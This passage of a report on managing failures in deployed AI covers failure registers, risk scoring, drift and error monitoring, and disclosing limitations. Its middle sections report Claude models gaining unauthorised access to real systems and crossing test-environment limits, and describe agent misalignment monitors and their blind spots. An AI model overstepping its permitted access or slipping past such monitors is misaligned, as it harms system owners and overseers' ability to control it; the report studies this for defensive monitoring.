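At least one newer method, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), does better than Domino on standard tests. It works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "medium size", and then choose an answer from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the model's answers on cases it got wrong, groups those cases by their predicted concepts, and reports which concepts define each group. The table shows what share of the ten most typical cases in the best-matching group belonged to a known weak subgroup.

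| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 62% | 25% | 83% |
| Faces | 64% | 40% | 84% |
| Cats and dogs | 86% | 50% | 91% |
| Sums of two digits | 41% | 50% | 100% |

These figures are not comparable with the 36% above, because each dataset had just two known weak subgroups. CB-SLICE also found some that were not already known. In the digit task, the model often read a 3 on the right as a 2, and so gave 5 instead of 6 as the sum. In the bird task, land birds photographed over water were one of the two known weak subgroups, but the model classified about 80% of them correctly. In one group of failures, it had also misjudged the birds' size. If a register entry gave only "water in the background" as the triggering condition, reviewers would receive many cases that the model had classified correctly.

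The method needs a concept bottleneck model and training images with labelled concepts, which few operators have. Konforti and colleagues warn that the method may work less well if those labels are incomplete or inaccurate. They did not test whether people using it reach correct conclusions.

### Ranking failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which aircraft and car makers have long used, is a way of both listing and ranking failures. A team from several professions draws a flowchart of a process and notes how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and calculates

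risk priority number = severity × probability × difficulty of detection

The team deals with the highest numbers first.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two teams' failure analyses of the use of two antibiotics with a hospital trust's incident database. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had thought of. The teams' scores for severity and probability also did not correlate significantly with those in the database, but this is weaker evidence against the teams because staff probably reported only some of the incidents.

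A more basic flaw in multiplying the scores is that they are ordinal, meaning that they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose failure A scores 9, 2 and 5 and failure B scores 4, 5 and 5. The products are 90 and 100, so B comes first. If the team had numbered its top two severity levels 12 and 15 instead of 9 and 10, their order would be the same, but A's product would be 120 and A would come first.

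*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) shows how badly multiplying scores to rank failures can go wrong. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products. Among defects that affect a third of vehicles, the car industry's definitions can give a score of 360 both to a dangerous defect that engineers would probably catch at the design stage and to a cosmetic one that they could not catch.

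Wheeler suggests scoring each aspect from 1 to 5 and writing the scores side by side, with severity first and probability second. A failure coded 511 then comes before one coded 455. A reader objected that this can also mislead, since a slightly less severe failure might be far more common and harder to detect. The objection is fair, but the code at least makes the priority given to severity explicit. The car industry has since dropped the product of the scores as well. A 2019 handbook from US and German industry groups replaced it with a table that assigns each combination of scores to one of three priority levels, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*.

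Multiplying real quantities is still sound. In the entry above, the number of extra errors per week times the cost per error gives a weekly cost, which the operator can compare with the weekly cost of any other failure. Scores substitute for these quantities when nobody can measure how often a failure occurs or agree on a price for the harm.

### Separating the setting from the behaviour

Someone writing an entry can easily confuse the circumstances of a failure with its cause. Anthropic had to separate the two in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four incidents where Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises.

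| | Anthropic's conclusion | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | An outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the instructions told the models it was not | Better isolation and stricter rules for partners |
| Behaviour | Biased reasoning, in which models dismissed evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task | New tests before release, and monitors that can stop a run |
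| Cause | No single root cause; leaving some alignment exercises out of one model's training probably contributed | More such exercises, and repairs to flawed training tasks |

If Anthropic had recorded only the faulty connection, it could have closed the entry once the connection was fixed. But the behaviour also appeared in simulations of ordinary software work, where Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, tried to cross the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

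Anthropic's diagnosis also changed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. The number of known incidents also rose, because a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some that also involved internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe. A register should therefore give the date and evidence for each suspected cause, and state which records staff have searched.

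Anthropic now tests new models on exercises that have no permitted solution. In one such simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for the two newer models. The newer models did so only when they said their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the test may not predict what they would do to real systems. The evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

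### Using the register to retrain

A good entry saves work when retraining begins. To get 400 labelled partner cases from a random sample, staff at the invented site would have to label about 2,000 cases. With the source code from the register, they can select 400 partner cases directly. They still need ordinary cases so that the model does not learn from a distorted mix.

The entry also records in advance what the new model has to achieve. The team can reserve the roughly 400 partner cases from weeks 5 and 6 for the closing test. When the answers arrive in week 10, the team can compare the number of errors with the agreed limit of 44 instead of debating what would be good enough. Saved examples such as P-0417 are useful for a quick check only if the team keeps them out of the training data.

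### Gaps, stale entries and narrow repairs

A register lists only the failures that someone has found, so a short list may mean only that staff have not looked very hard. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that both gave mixed signs about whether it was real and set a task with no permitted solution.

Entries also go out of date. If the retrained model handles partner cases well but nobody closes the entry about them, the hypothetical site will keep paying $1,000 a week for unnecessary review. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, its instructions, its tools or the surrounding workflow, and rerunning the tests that the change affects.

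Finally, a repair can fix the listed failure but not the general fault behind it. Suppose the model does badly on cases from any new source. After retraining on partner cases, it would pass the closing test, but a second agency that sent 200 cases a week could again add 48 errors. The team could check for this before release by training a trial model without one known source and testing it on cases from that source.

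## Monitoring the system while the gap remains

At the invented site, human review of the partner agency's cases has cut the error rate to 9.2%, but the rate could rise again before the retrained model is ready if another kind of unfamiliar case appears or the reviewers become less careful. To catch such a rise, the site has to decide what to measure, on which cases and how often, what triggers an alarm, and what somebody must then do. The table gives one possible plan.

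| Choice | Plan for the invented site |
|---|---|
| What to measure | The share of final decisions that prove wrong, whether the model or a person made them; also blank fields and failed matches in the incoming data |
| On which cases | For errors, 100 of the 1,000 weekly cases, chosen at random; for data faults, all of them |
| How often | Errors weekly, as correct answers arrive; data faults daily |
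| What triggers an alarm | A running score, explained below, reaches 3 |
| What must follow | The head of case review checks the data feed within a day, has staff check 700 more cases from the same weeks, and then decides whether to extend human review or switch the model off |

### Why changes in inputs are a poor substitute for errors

Engineers often monitor a model's inputs rather than its accuracy, because the correct answers can arrive late or never. However, Leest and colleagues point out that changes in inputs correlate only weakly with drops in performance. For example, a fault that blanks out a whole group of inputs may barely affect a model, while slightly out-of-date values in another input may seriously harm its performance.

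With large samples, statistical tests raise many alarms about trivial changes. Suppose the ages of a company's customers have a standard deviation of 15 years. With 50,000 customers in each of two periods, a standard test would usually detect a change of about three months in their average age, which is unlikely to matter to any model. If the company also tests 40 inputs every week at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms a week even when nothing has changed.

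Input tests can miss harmful shifts too. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on datasets where models were known to do worse. One method trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and raises an alarm if it succeeds. With 50 new cases, it detected the shift in 98% of trials on data about heart patients, but in only 4% of trials on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, so an alarm that went off at random at that rate would have detected the shift in the photographs more often.

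Mougan Navarro proposes monitoring how much each input contributes to the model's predictions. If an input changes but the model doesn't use it, its contribution stays the same and the method raises no alarm. This makes the alarms more relevant, but the method uses only the inputs and the model, so it cannot detect an outcome shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### How many correct answers an alarm needs

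The direct approach is to count errors in a random sample. Let p₀ be the current error rate and p₁ the higher rate that the site wants to detect. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of labelled cases is about

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 9.2% and p₁ = 12%, the site needs about 716 cases. It should expect 66 errors among them if the error rate is still 9.2% and 86 if it has risen to 12%, and it should raise the alarm at 79 or more errors.

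The site will have correct answers for some complete weeks because it needs them for retraining. Suppose it can check 100 cases in each of the other weeks. The next table shows how long it would take to detect rises of different sizes.

| Error rate rises from 9.2% to | Labelled cases needed | Weeks at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,279 | 83 |
| 12% | 716 | 7 |
| 14% | 256 | 3 |
| 20% | 57 | 1 |

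The label delay adds four weeks to each of these times, so the site would learn of a rise to 12% about 11 weeks after it began, when the retrained model is almost ready. By then the rise would have caused about 308 extra errors and cost $12,320. Tripling the number of checks would cut the seven weeks to between two and three, but would not shorten the four-week label delay.

Random sampling detects changes even more slowly in small groups. To detect a rise in the reviewers' error rate on partner cases from 8% to 16%, the site needs about 90 of those cases, and a weekly sample of 100 cases includes only 20 of them. For a group that makes up 2% of all cases, collecting 90 would take 45 weeks. Groups in the failure register therefore need their own samples.

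### Why repeated checks need a sequential test

The calculation above assumes that staff look at the result once, after 716 cases. In practice they will look every week, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. If they test each week's new cases separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 weeks is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Adding the new cases to the old ones before each test helps, but seven weekly looks still raise the chance from 5% to roughly 15%.

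A sequential test limits the overall chance of a false alarm across repeated checks. The site could keep a running score that starts at zero. Each wrong decision in the sample adds ln(0.12 / 0.092) = 0.266, and each correct decision subtracts ln(0.908 / 0.88) = 0.031. Staff would raise the alarm when the score reaches ln 20, which is about 3.

The score is the logarithm of the probability of the observed results at an error rate of 12% divided by their probability at 9.2%. This ratio starts at 1 and is never negative, and if the true rate is still 9.2%, it does not rise or fall on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 5%, so the total chance of a false alarm stays within 5% however often staff check.

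If the error rate is 12% from the start, the alarm comes after about 700 cases on average, much the same as with the single test. If the rate is 20%, it comes after about 110. But a rise that starts later takes longer to detect. After ten weeks at 9.2%, the score will have fallen to about −4, and at 12% it would then need about 16 weeks to reach 3. Staff can avoid this delay by resetting the score to zero whenever it becomes negative, but they will then get a false alarm roughly once a year.

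### D3M: monitoring disagreement between models

Nguyen and colleagues developed Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which needs no correct answers after deployment. Many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases but may disagree where the training data leave the answer open. D3M raises an alarm when this disagreement becomes unusually large.

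It works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over possible scores for each answer, instead of one fixed set of scores. The average prediction serves as the deployed model, and random draws from the distribution serve as alternatives.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a batch of familiar cases that the developers did not use for training. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers and records the largest share of cases on which any of them differs from the deployed model. It repeats this for 1,000 batches to learn what is normal.
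3. **Monitor.** The software calculates the same maximum for a batch of new cases. With a false-alarm rate of α, it raises an alarm if

largest disagreement on new cases ≥ (1 − α) quantile of the largest disagreements on familiar batches

With α = 10%, a new batch triggers an alarm if its maximum reaches the level that 90% of the familiar batches stay below. A change in the mix of cases does not matter if the alternatives still agree, which is how D3M is meant to ignore harmless shifts. D3M also does not need the training data after calibration, which helps hospitals and others with sensitive records.

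The researchers prove guarantees for an idealised version of the test with two possible answers. They assume that the relation between input and correct answer stays the same and that the model could in principle have learned the correct rule. If no plausible alternative disagrees with the model more on the new inputs than on the old ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most α plus a small term that shrinks as the training set grows. If the largest possible disagreement has increased, the test detects the increase with high probability, given enough cases. The real method samples alternatives at random instead of searching for the one that disagrees most, so it only approximates the idealised version.

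Under these assumptions, any shift that increases errors must also increase disagreement with at least one alternative, the correct rule. But more disagreement does not necessarily mean more errors. The paper gives a condition under which it would, but no real shift can meet it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new input distributions, and by definition no rate can change by more than that distance. An alarm from D3M is therefore a reason to label some cases, but it does not prove that the model has become worse.

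D3M can also miss harm. If the original model is poorly trained, the alternatives may already disagree so much on familiar cases that new disagreement does not stand out. The chance of detection then falls to about the false-alarm rate, however many cases the operator collects. D3M also cannot detect an outcome shift when the inputs are unchanged, because the alternatives give the same answers as before.

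The next table shows how often D3M detected harmful shifts, with α set to 10%.

| New cases in the batch | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Results with small batches varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart patients at 50 cases. An older method, Detectron, detected more of the shifts at 50 cases in the heart data (82%) and the photographs (83%), but it needs the training data and has to fine-tune models during monitoring.

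These figures probably make D3M look better than it is. The researchers chose its settings partly by how well it detected these same shifts, and counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. An operator can check the false-alarm rate before launch but cannot tune a monitor for a shift that has not happened.

A more realistic test used a model that predicted death within 14 days and records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. Over several years the model's performance barely declined, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. The researchers then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with growing shares of patients over 85. Its performance fell, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives.

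D3M's limit on false alarms applies to each batch, not to a whole period of monitoring. If the invented site tested 200 new cases every working day at α = 10%, it would make 60 checks in 12 weeks and should expect about six false alarms. The site could use D3M to decide when to label more cases, and the sequential score to decide when to change how the system operates.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

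Outcome shift can only show up in correct answers, so a monitor needs at least a few. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, get more out of a small number by adding machine-made labels. A second model labels all the cases, and people supply the correct answers for a random few. Call the error rate according to the second model's labels the apparent error rate. The estimate is then

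true error rate in the checked sample + η · (apparent error rate in the unchecked cases − apparent error rate in the checked sample)

where η controls how much the estimate relies on the machine labels. Suppose staff check 100 of 1,000 cases and find that 10% are wrong. The second model's labels imply an error rate of 6% for those 100 cases and 7% for the other 900. With η = 1, the estimate is 10% + (7% − 6%) = 11%. The second model finds too few errors, but this bias cancels because it affects both apparent rates equally on average. The remaining difference suggests that the 100 checked cases happened to be slightly easier than the rest.

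The benefit depends on how well apparent errors match real ones. If ρ is the correlation between them, n the number of checked cases and N the number of unchecked cases, the best choice of η multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

With ρ = 0.7, the site's 100 weekly checks would be as informative as 179 checks without machine labels. Reaching the precision of 716 checks would then take four weeks instead of seven. With ρ = 0.3, the 100 checks would be as informative as only 109.

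To turn these estimates into an alarm, the method compares the average error rate since monitoring began with the original error rate. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average error rate since the start > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance

The lower bound is designed to hold at every step at once, so the operator can look at it as often as necessary. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the operator sets. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift and however bad the second model is, as long as the checked and unchecked cases come from the same source and the operator sets η using only earlier data. A poor second model can still delay an alarm.

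Zhang and colleagues tested prediction-powered monitoring on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions on general knowledge, medicine and social situations. Each step provided one question with a known answer and 15 with machine-made labels. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions, chosen because a larger model had got them wrong. The average error rate passed the permitted level at about step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the known answers did so at about step 530.

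So even the faster method needed about 220 more known answers and 3,300 machine-labelled questions after the limit was passed. Better labelling models shortened the wait. The next table gives the average step at which the alarm went off for each labelling model, with η fixed at 1 and with η adjusted to recent data.

| Labelling model | Fixed η | Adjusted η |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
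| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

In a test on images with increasing noise, the true rate passed the limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only known answers raised one at about step 800. A method that used no correct answers after deployment never raised an alarm.

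The gains are modest partly because machine labels widen the range of values a single estimate can take, and the guarantee has to allow for the extremes. Averaging from the first step also delays the alarm when a rise follows a long good period, as it does with the simple score. Zhang and colleagues chose this average to detect lasting deterioration. They generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarm further.

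The basic method needs some correct answers at every step. The researchers also tested a version that needs them only at some steps, but it relies on an extra assumption about errors in between. Label delay causes a different problem because, at the invented site, the answers that correct the machine labels arrive four weeks late, so a fully corrected estimate gives the error rate from a month ago.

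### Monitoring language-model agents

An agent can do serious harm in one step, such as by deleting a database, so its operator also needs a monitor that reacts to individual actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes one that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions in a situation with serious consequences, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, the system covers the company's Astra models in ChatGPT, in its coding agent Codex and in software that other companies build on the models.

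For those other companies, coverage depends on which programming interface their software uses and how it keeps track of a conversation.

| Connection to the model | What the monitoring can do |
|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that lets OpenAI recognise later requests as part of the same conversation | Send alerts and block further steps |
| Responses API, without such a feature | Send alerts only |
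| Chat Completions API | Nothing, though other safety checks still apply |

A company receives alerts only if it has set up a server for them, and setting one up does not switch on automatic blocking. So a developer could be wrong to assume that every request has the same protection.

The monitor reviews the agent's work as it happens instead of approving each step in advance, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts. Blocking the conversation afterward does not undo the action. OpenAI also warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

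The guide says that after a block, the company's software should stop sending actions for that conversation and should not retry automatically. It should keep the relevant records and show the available information to the person responsible, who then compares the agent's actions with the intended task. Software that uses the API cannot resume the conversation. In ChatGPT, a user can sometimes read the findings and let the agent continue, but OpenAI advises leaving the task stopped if the user can't tell whether continuing is appropriate.

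The number of flags is not an error rate, because it can rise when people use the agent more, when the company moves its software to a covered interface or when OpenAI makes the monitor more sensitive. An agent can also write a wrong report without taking any action that the monitor would flag as serious. To estimate the error rate, an operator still has to check a random sample of finished tasks, including those without flags.

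AI judges can help find problems that users do not report. OpenAI's alignment blog describes judges that review millions of conversations. They found problems that users had described, problems suggested by a change in a user's tone, and problems that users did not appear to have noticed. But monitors that read a model's reasoning catch less when the reasoning reveals less, as with GPT-6 Astra. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep agents open to monitoring.

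### Deciding in advance what an alarm requires

An alarm is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it. Rao and colleagues' March 2026 report for NIST drew on three workshops with experts from government, industry and academia, and on a review of 87 papers. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who is responsible for fixing a problem and who has the power to act on a finding.

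The report also lists earlier obstacles. Organisations may have no agreed baseline or no threshold for action, and correct answers may be late, expensive or unavailable. Participants did not agree on how often to monitor, and one asked whether "continuous" monitoring means continuous. Because the report collects views from notes and published papers, it cannot establish how common each problem is, but it does show that experienced practitioners still lack answers to basic questions about alarms.

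A plan has to allow for false alarms, because staff who see too many will start to ignore alarms. Suppose a monitor checks once a week, has a 5% false-alarm rate and detects 80% of harmful rises, which occur in 20 of 1,000 weeks. Over those 1,000 weeks, it will raise 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about three quarters of its alarms will be false.

The operator could respond to the first alarm by running a second check on fresh cases, and take costly action only if both checks agree. With two equally good, independent checks, seven of the 20 harmful rises would go undetected at first, instead of four, but only two or three false alarms would remain, alongside about 13 correct ones. This is why the invented site's plan starts with 700 more checks. If an error could kill someone, the operator should restrict the system at the first alarm and investigate afterwards.

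Asking users for feedback can also tire them. A workshop participant warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so an error rate estimated from the responses would probably be too high.

### Privacy

The records that make an alarm easy to investigate may contain medical information, business secrets or private conversations. Rao and colleagues note that even records without names can identify people through timestamps and details of what they did. Some operators reduce the risk by publishing only totals, but reviewers cannot tell from a total what went wrong in a particular case.

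When OpenAI monitors its own coding agents, an automated monitor reads the full conversations, including the model's reasoning, and people see only those that appear problematic, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. The monitor covers more than 99.9% of the traffic. This protects the staff's privacy better than general human review, but nobody will notice what the monitor misses unless people also read a small random sample of the unflagged conversations.

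Some customers choose not to let OpenAI retain their data. If the monitor ends one of their chats, OpenAI cannot give them a detailed explanation, and they cannot resume the chat. These customers need their own records of what the agent did so that they can investigate the alarm.

### When intervention hides the outcome

A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes can register successful help as a model error, as in the earlier readmission example, where help cut patients' risk of returning from 40% to 20%. One workshop participant asked the NIST authors how linking monitoring more closely to intervention would affect drift monitoring.

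Withholding help from a few randomly chosen patients would reveal the untreated risk, but it can be slow and harmful. If the hospital helps 200 such patients a month and withholds help from another 20, it should expect eight of those 20 to return. Eight returns would show only that the untreated risk is between about 22% and 61%. After a year, with 240 untreated patients, the hospital could narrow the range to about 34% to 46%, but few hospitals could justify the 48 or so returns that help could have prevented.

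An operator can sometimes find the correct answer without withholding anything. A bank that blocks suspicious payments can ask a random sample of the customers whose payments it blocked whether they made them. If it checked only the payments it allowed, it would not discover how many legitimate ones it had blocked.

Human review at the invented site hides the model's errors in a similar way. Because people decide the partner cases, the site's overall error rate would stay at 9.2% even if the model's error rate on those cases rose from 32% to 50%. This is another reason to keep running the model on those cases in the background and to calculate its error rate on them separately. Otherwise, the site could end the review because the overall rate looks good, and the model's errors would immediately affect real decisions.

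## Telling users and regulators what the system cannot do

The staff who monitor the invented site's model know that it gets about a third of the partner agency's cases wrong. Other people could use this information too, but what they need to know depends on what they can do about it.

| Reader | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff relying on one answer | Ignore the answer or pass the case to a colleague | Whether the case is of the affected kind, and how often such an answer is wrong |
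| The organisation that runs the model | Redirect cases, move the cut-off or switch the model off | Error rates by group, the number of cases behind them, and the model version |
| The supplier of the model | Repair it and warn other customers | The conditions of the failure, with saved examples |
| A regulator | Demand records, or order a correction or withdrawal | How many people the failure affects, how badly, since when, and what the operator has done |
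| A person whose case the model decided | Ask for a new decision, or complain | That a model was involved, that it did badly on cases like theirs, and where to appeal |

Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing, including about incidents, among the obstacles to every kind of monitoring. Sharing would also make the estimates more precise. The site's figure of 32% comes from only 80 labelled cases. If two other customers each checked 80 similar cases and found about the same rate, the supplier could pool the results and narrow the likely range from 22–42% to 26–38%.

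### Wording a limitation so that people can act on it

Suppose the site put this notice on every screen: "Results may be less accurate in some cases. Please use your judgement." The notice would be true of any model and would give staff no reason to treat a partner case differently from any other. They would therefore have to distrust every answer a little or ignore the notice.

A more useful notice for the same staff might read:

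> In a check of 80 cases with source code P (partner agency), the model was wrong about 32% of the time. The true error rate for these cases is probably between 22% and 42%, compared with about 9.5% for other cases. You should decide code P cases yourself, without using the model's answer. This notice expires in week 16.

Staff can see the source code before they decide, so they know when the notice applies. The range shows that the problem is real even on the most favourable reading. Staff can also see from the comparison that they need not distrust everything else. Without the instruction, each person would have to work out what a 32% error rate means for the case they are handling.

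Even this notice leaves out something that matters to a person with one answer in front of them. Suppose that the model clears 150 of the 200 weekly partner cases and flags 50, and that 60 of its 64 errors are wrong clearances. Then

error rate among clearances = 60 / 150 = 40%

error rate among flags = 4 / 50 = 8%

A flag on a partner case would be about as reliable as the model was in testing, but a clearance would be wrong two times in five. If the site had too few reviewers for all 200 cases, it could have them check only the clearances, which would include nearly all the errors. The 80 labelled cases can give only a rough idea of how errors divide between flags and clearances, so the site would need more labels before relying on that division.

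People outside the organisation need different wording. A person whose case came through the partner agency doesn't know what source code P is and cannot switch anything off. A letter could tell them that a computer model helped decide their case, that it made unusually many mistakes on cases from that agency between two given dates, and that a person will decide the case again if they ask. A regulator needs the totals: 200 cases a week, of which about 64 were wrong before human review began and about 16 have been wrong since.

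### Model cards, system cards and instructions for use

Developers usually publish a model's limitations in a model card, a short document that lists its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), which recommended giving results separately for different groups of people. Some companies later added system cards, which also cover the data sources, filters and other software in a product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports Meta's argument for them, that the risk arises in the whole system. The safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models are system cards in this sense. Instructions for use are for the organisation that will run the system, and the law prescribes their content for some products.

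Model cards often lack detail on a model's limitations, where operators need it most. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing it needs. Many mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests, but few covered them in depth. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all the cards it studied described intended uses, but fewer described inappropriate uses or limitations, such as which languages a model supports.

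The figures that a model card does report may not hold elsewhere. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what others measured when they reused the models. Such a gap can arise even when providers are honest. The developer of the invented model could correctly report an 8% error rate and fill in every field of a model card without having seen any partner cases. The operator therefore has to add a page about its own site.

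It would be a mistake to judge a system by how complete its documentation is. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard format for reporting language models' test results, with a score for how completely a developer has reported them. The paper warns of "safetywashing", in which developers use a high score as evidence that their tests were good, although the score measures only how complete the reporting is.

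A better check is to compare a developer's predictions with what happened. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish forecasts of misbehaviour in their system cards and later add the real rates. Across 60 of OpenAI's forecasts, most of them made in retrospect, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts separated common problems from rare ones well, but a reader who saw only the calculator-hacking forecast would have thought that problem almost solved. With the record of earlier errors as well, the reader would know how much error to allow for.

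### Whether people act on what they learn

A clear notice helps only if people use it. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tested this by using software to find and describe the situations in which a model tends to fail, then teaching those descriptions to people who would work with the model. The teaching made people more accurate at classifying images with help from an image-recognition model, but not at answering exam-style questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model.

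In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason. They suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may correctly distrust the model and still not know the answer. So they repeated the experiment with 20 people and asked only whether they would use the model for each question. Each person judged 20 questions, learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same 20 again.

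After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures better. The average improvement was large relative to the variation between people (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science improved by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it. But no control group judged the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The participants were doctoral students and their friends. The researchers had first tried paid online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six to have understood the task. Busy staff may not read a notice any more carefully than those workers read the instructions.

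After the lesson, people's predictions became more accurate in ten of the 15 question categories but less accurate in four. For questions on moral scenarios, accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. People seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them, which is a good reason to define a limitation by something as plain as a source code.

Poor descriptions may also explain the earlier failure. Stringham and colleagues tested whether software could rediscover weaknesses they already knew about, and scored each match from 1 to 5. The method from the 2023 experiment averaged at most 3.25 on any set of errors, and a description that scored 3 often left out something important. A simpler method, which gave another language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, often scored close to 4.

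To decide which weaknesses are worth teaching, they propose two measures:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

At the invented site, the partner cases account for 64 of the 140 errors, a coverage of 46%. The model got 64 of these cases wrong and 136 right, an error ratio of 0.47. This is just under the cut-off of 0.5 that the researchers used, at which a model is wrong one time in three. The researchers stress that the right cut-off depends on the stakes, and with nearly half of all errors in one group, a notice is clearly worth writing.

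These measures have to be recalculated for every model. On a set of school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem were above the cut-off for GPT-3.5-turbo, and they covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one kind was above it for GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. As models improve, their remaining errors may be harder to describe in a short notice, and people who rely on an old notice may avoid tasks that the new model does well.

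Showing people the model's answer can also undermine a warning. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, and seeing the answers did not meaningfully improve accuracy. The experiment did not test a warning, but it supports the invented site's decision to hide the model's answer from the people who review partner cases.

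Expressing doubt about a particular answer seems to work better in the first person. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A permanent line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can make mistakes is even more general, so there is little reason to expect it to help much.

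People do respond to errors they see for themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people created diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used the tool less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. At the invented site, correct answers take four weeks to arrive, so staff would rarely see an error when it happened. A notice has to replace seeing errors firsthand, and none of these studies tested how well a written error rate does so in a real workplace.

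### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets out much of what providers and deployers of high-risk systems will have to disclose. A provider develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions for use must state the accuracy deployers can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, Article 72 covers monitoring by the provider, and Article 73 covers serious incidents.

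| Duty | Who must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| State the expected accuracy and what may affect it | Provider | In the instructions for use |
| Collect and analyse data on performance | Provider | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| Investigate a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and inform the authorities | Provider | Investigate immediately on learning of the risk |
| Report a serious incident | Provider | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure |
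| Report such a risk to the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use | Deployer | Without undue delay |
| Inform people that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them | Deployer | No deadline in the article |

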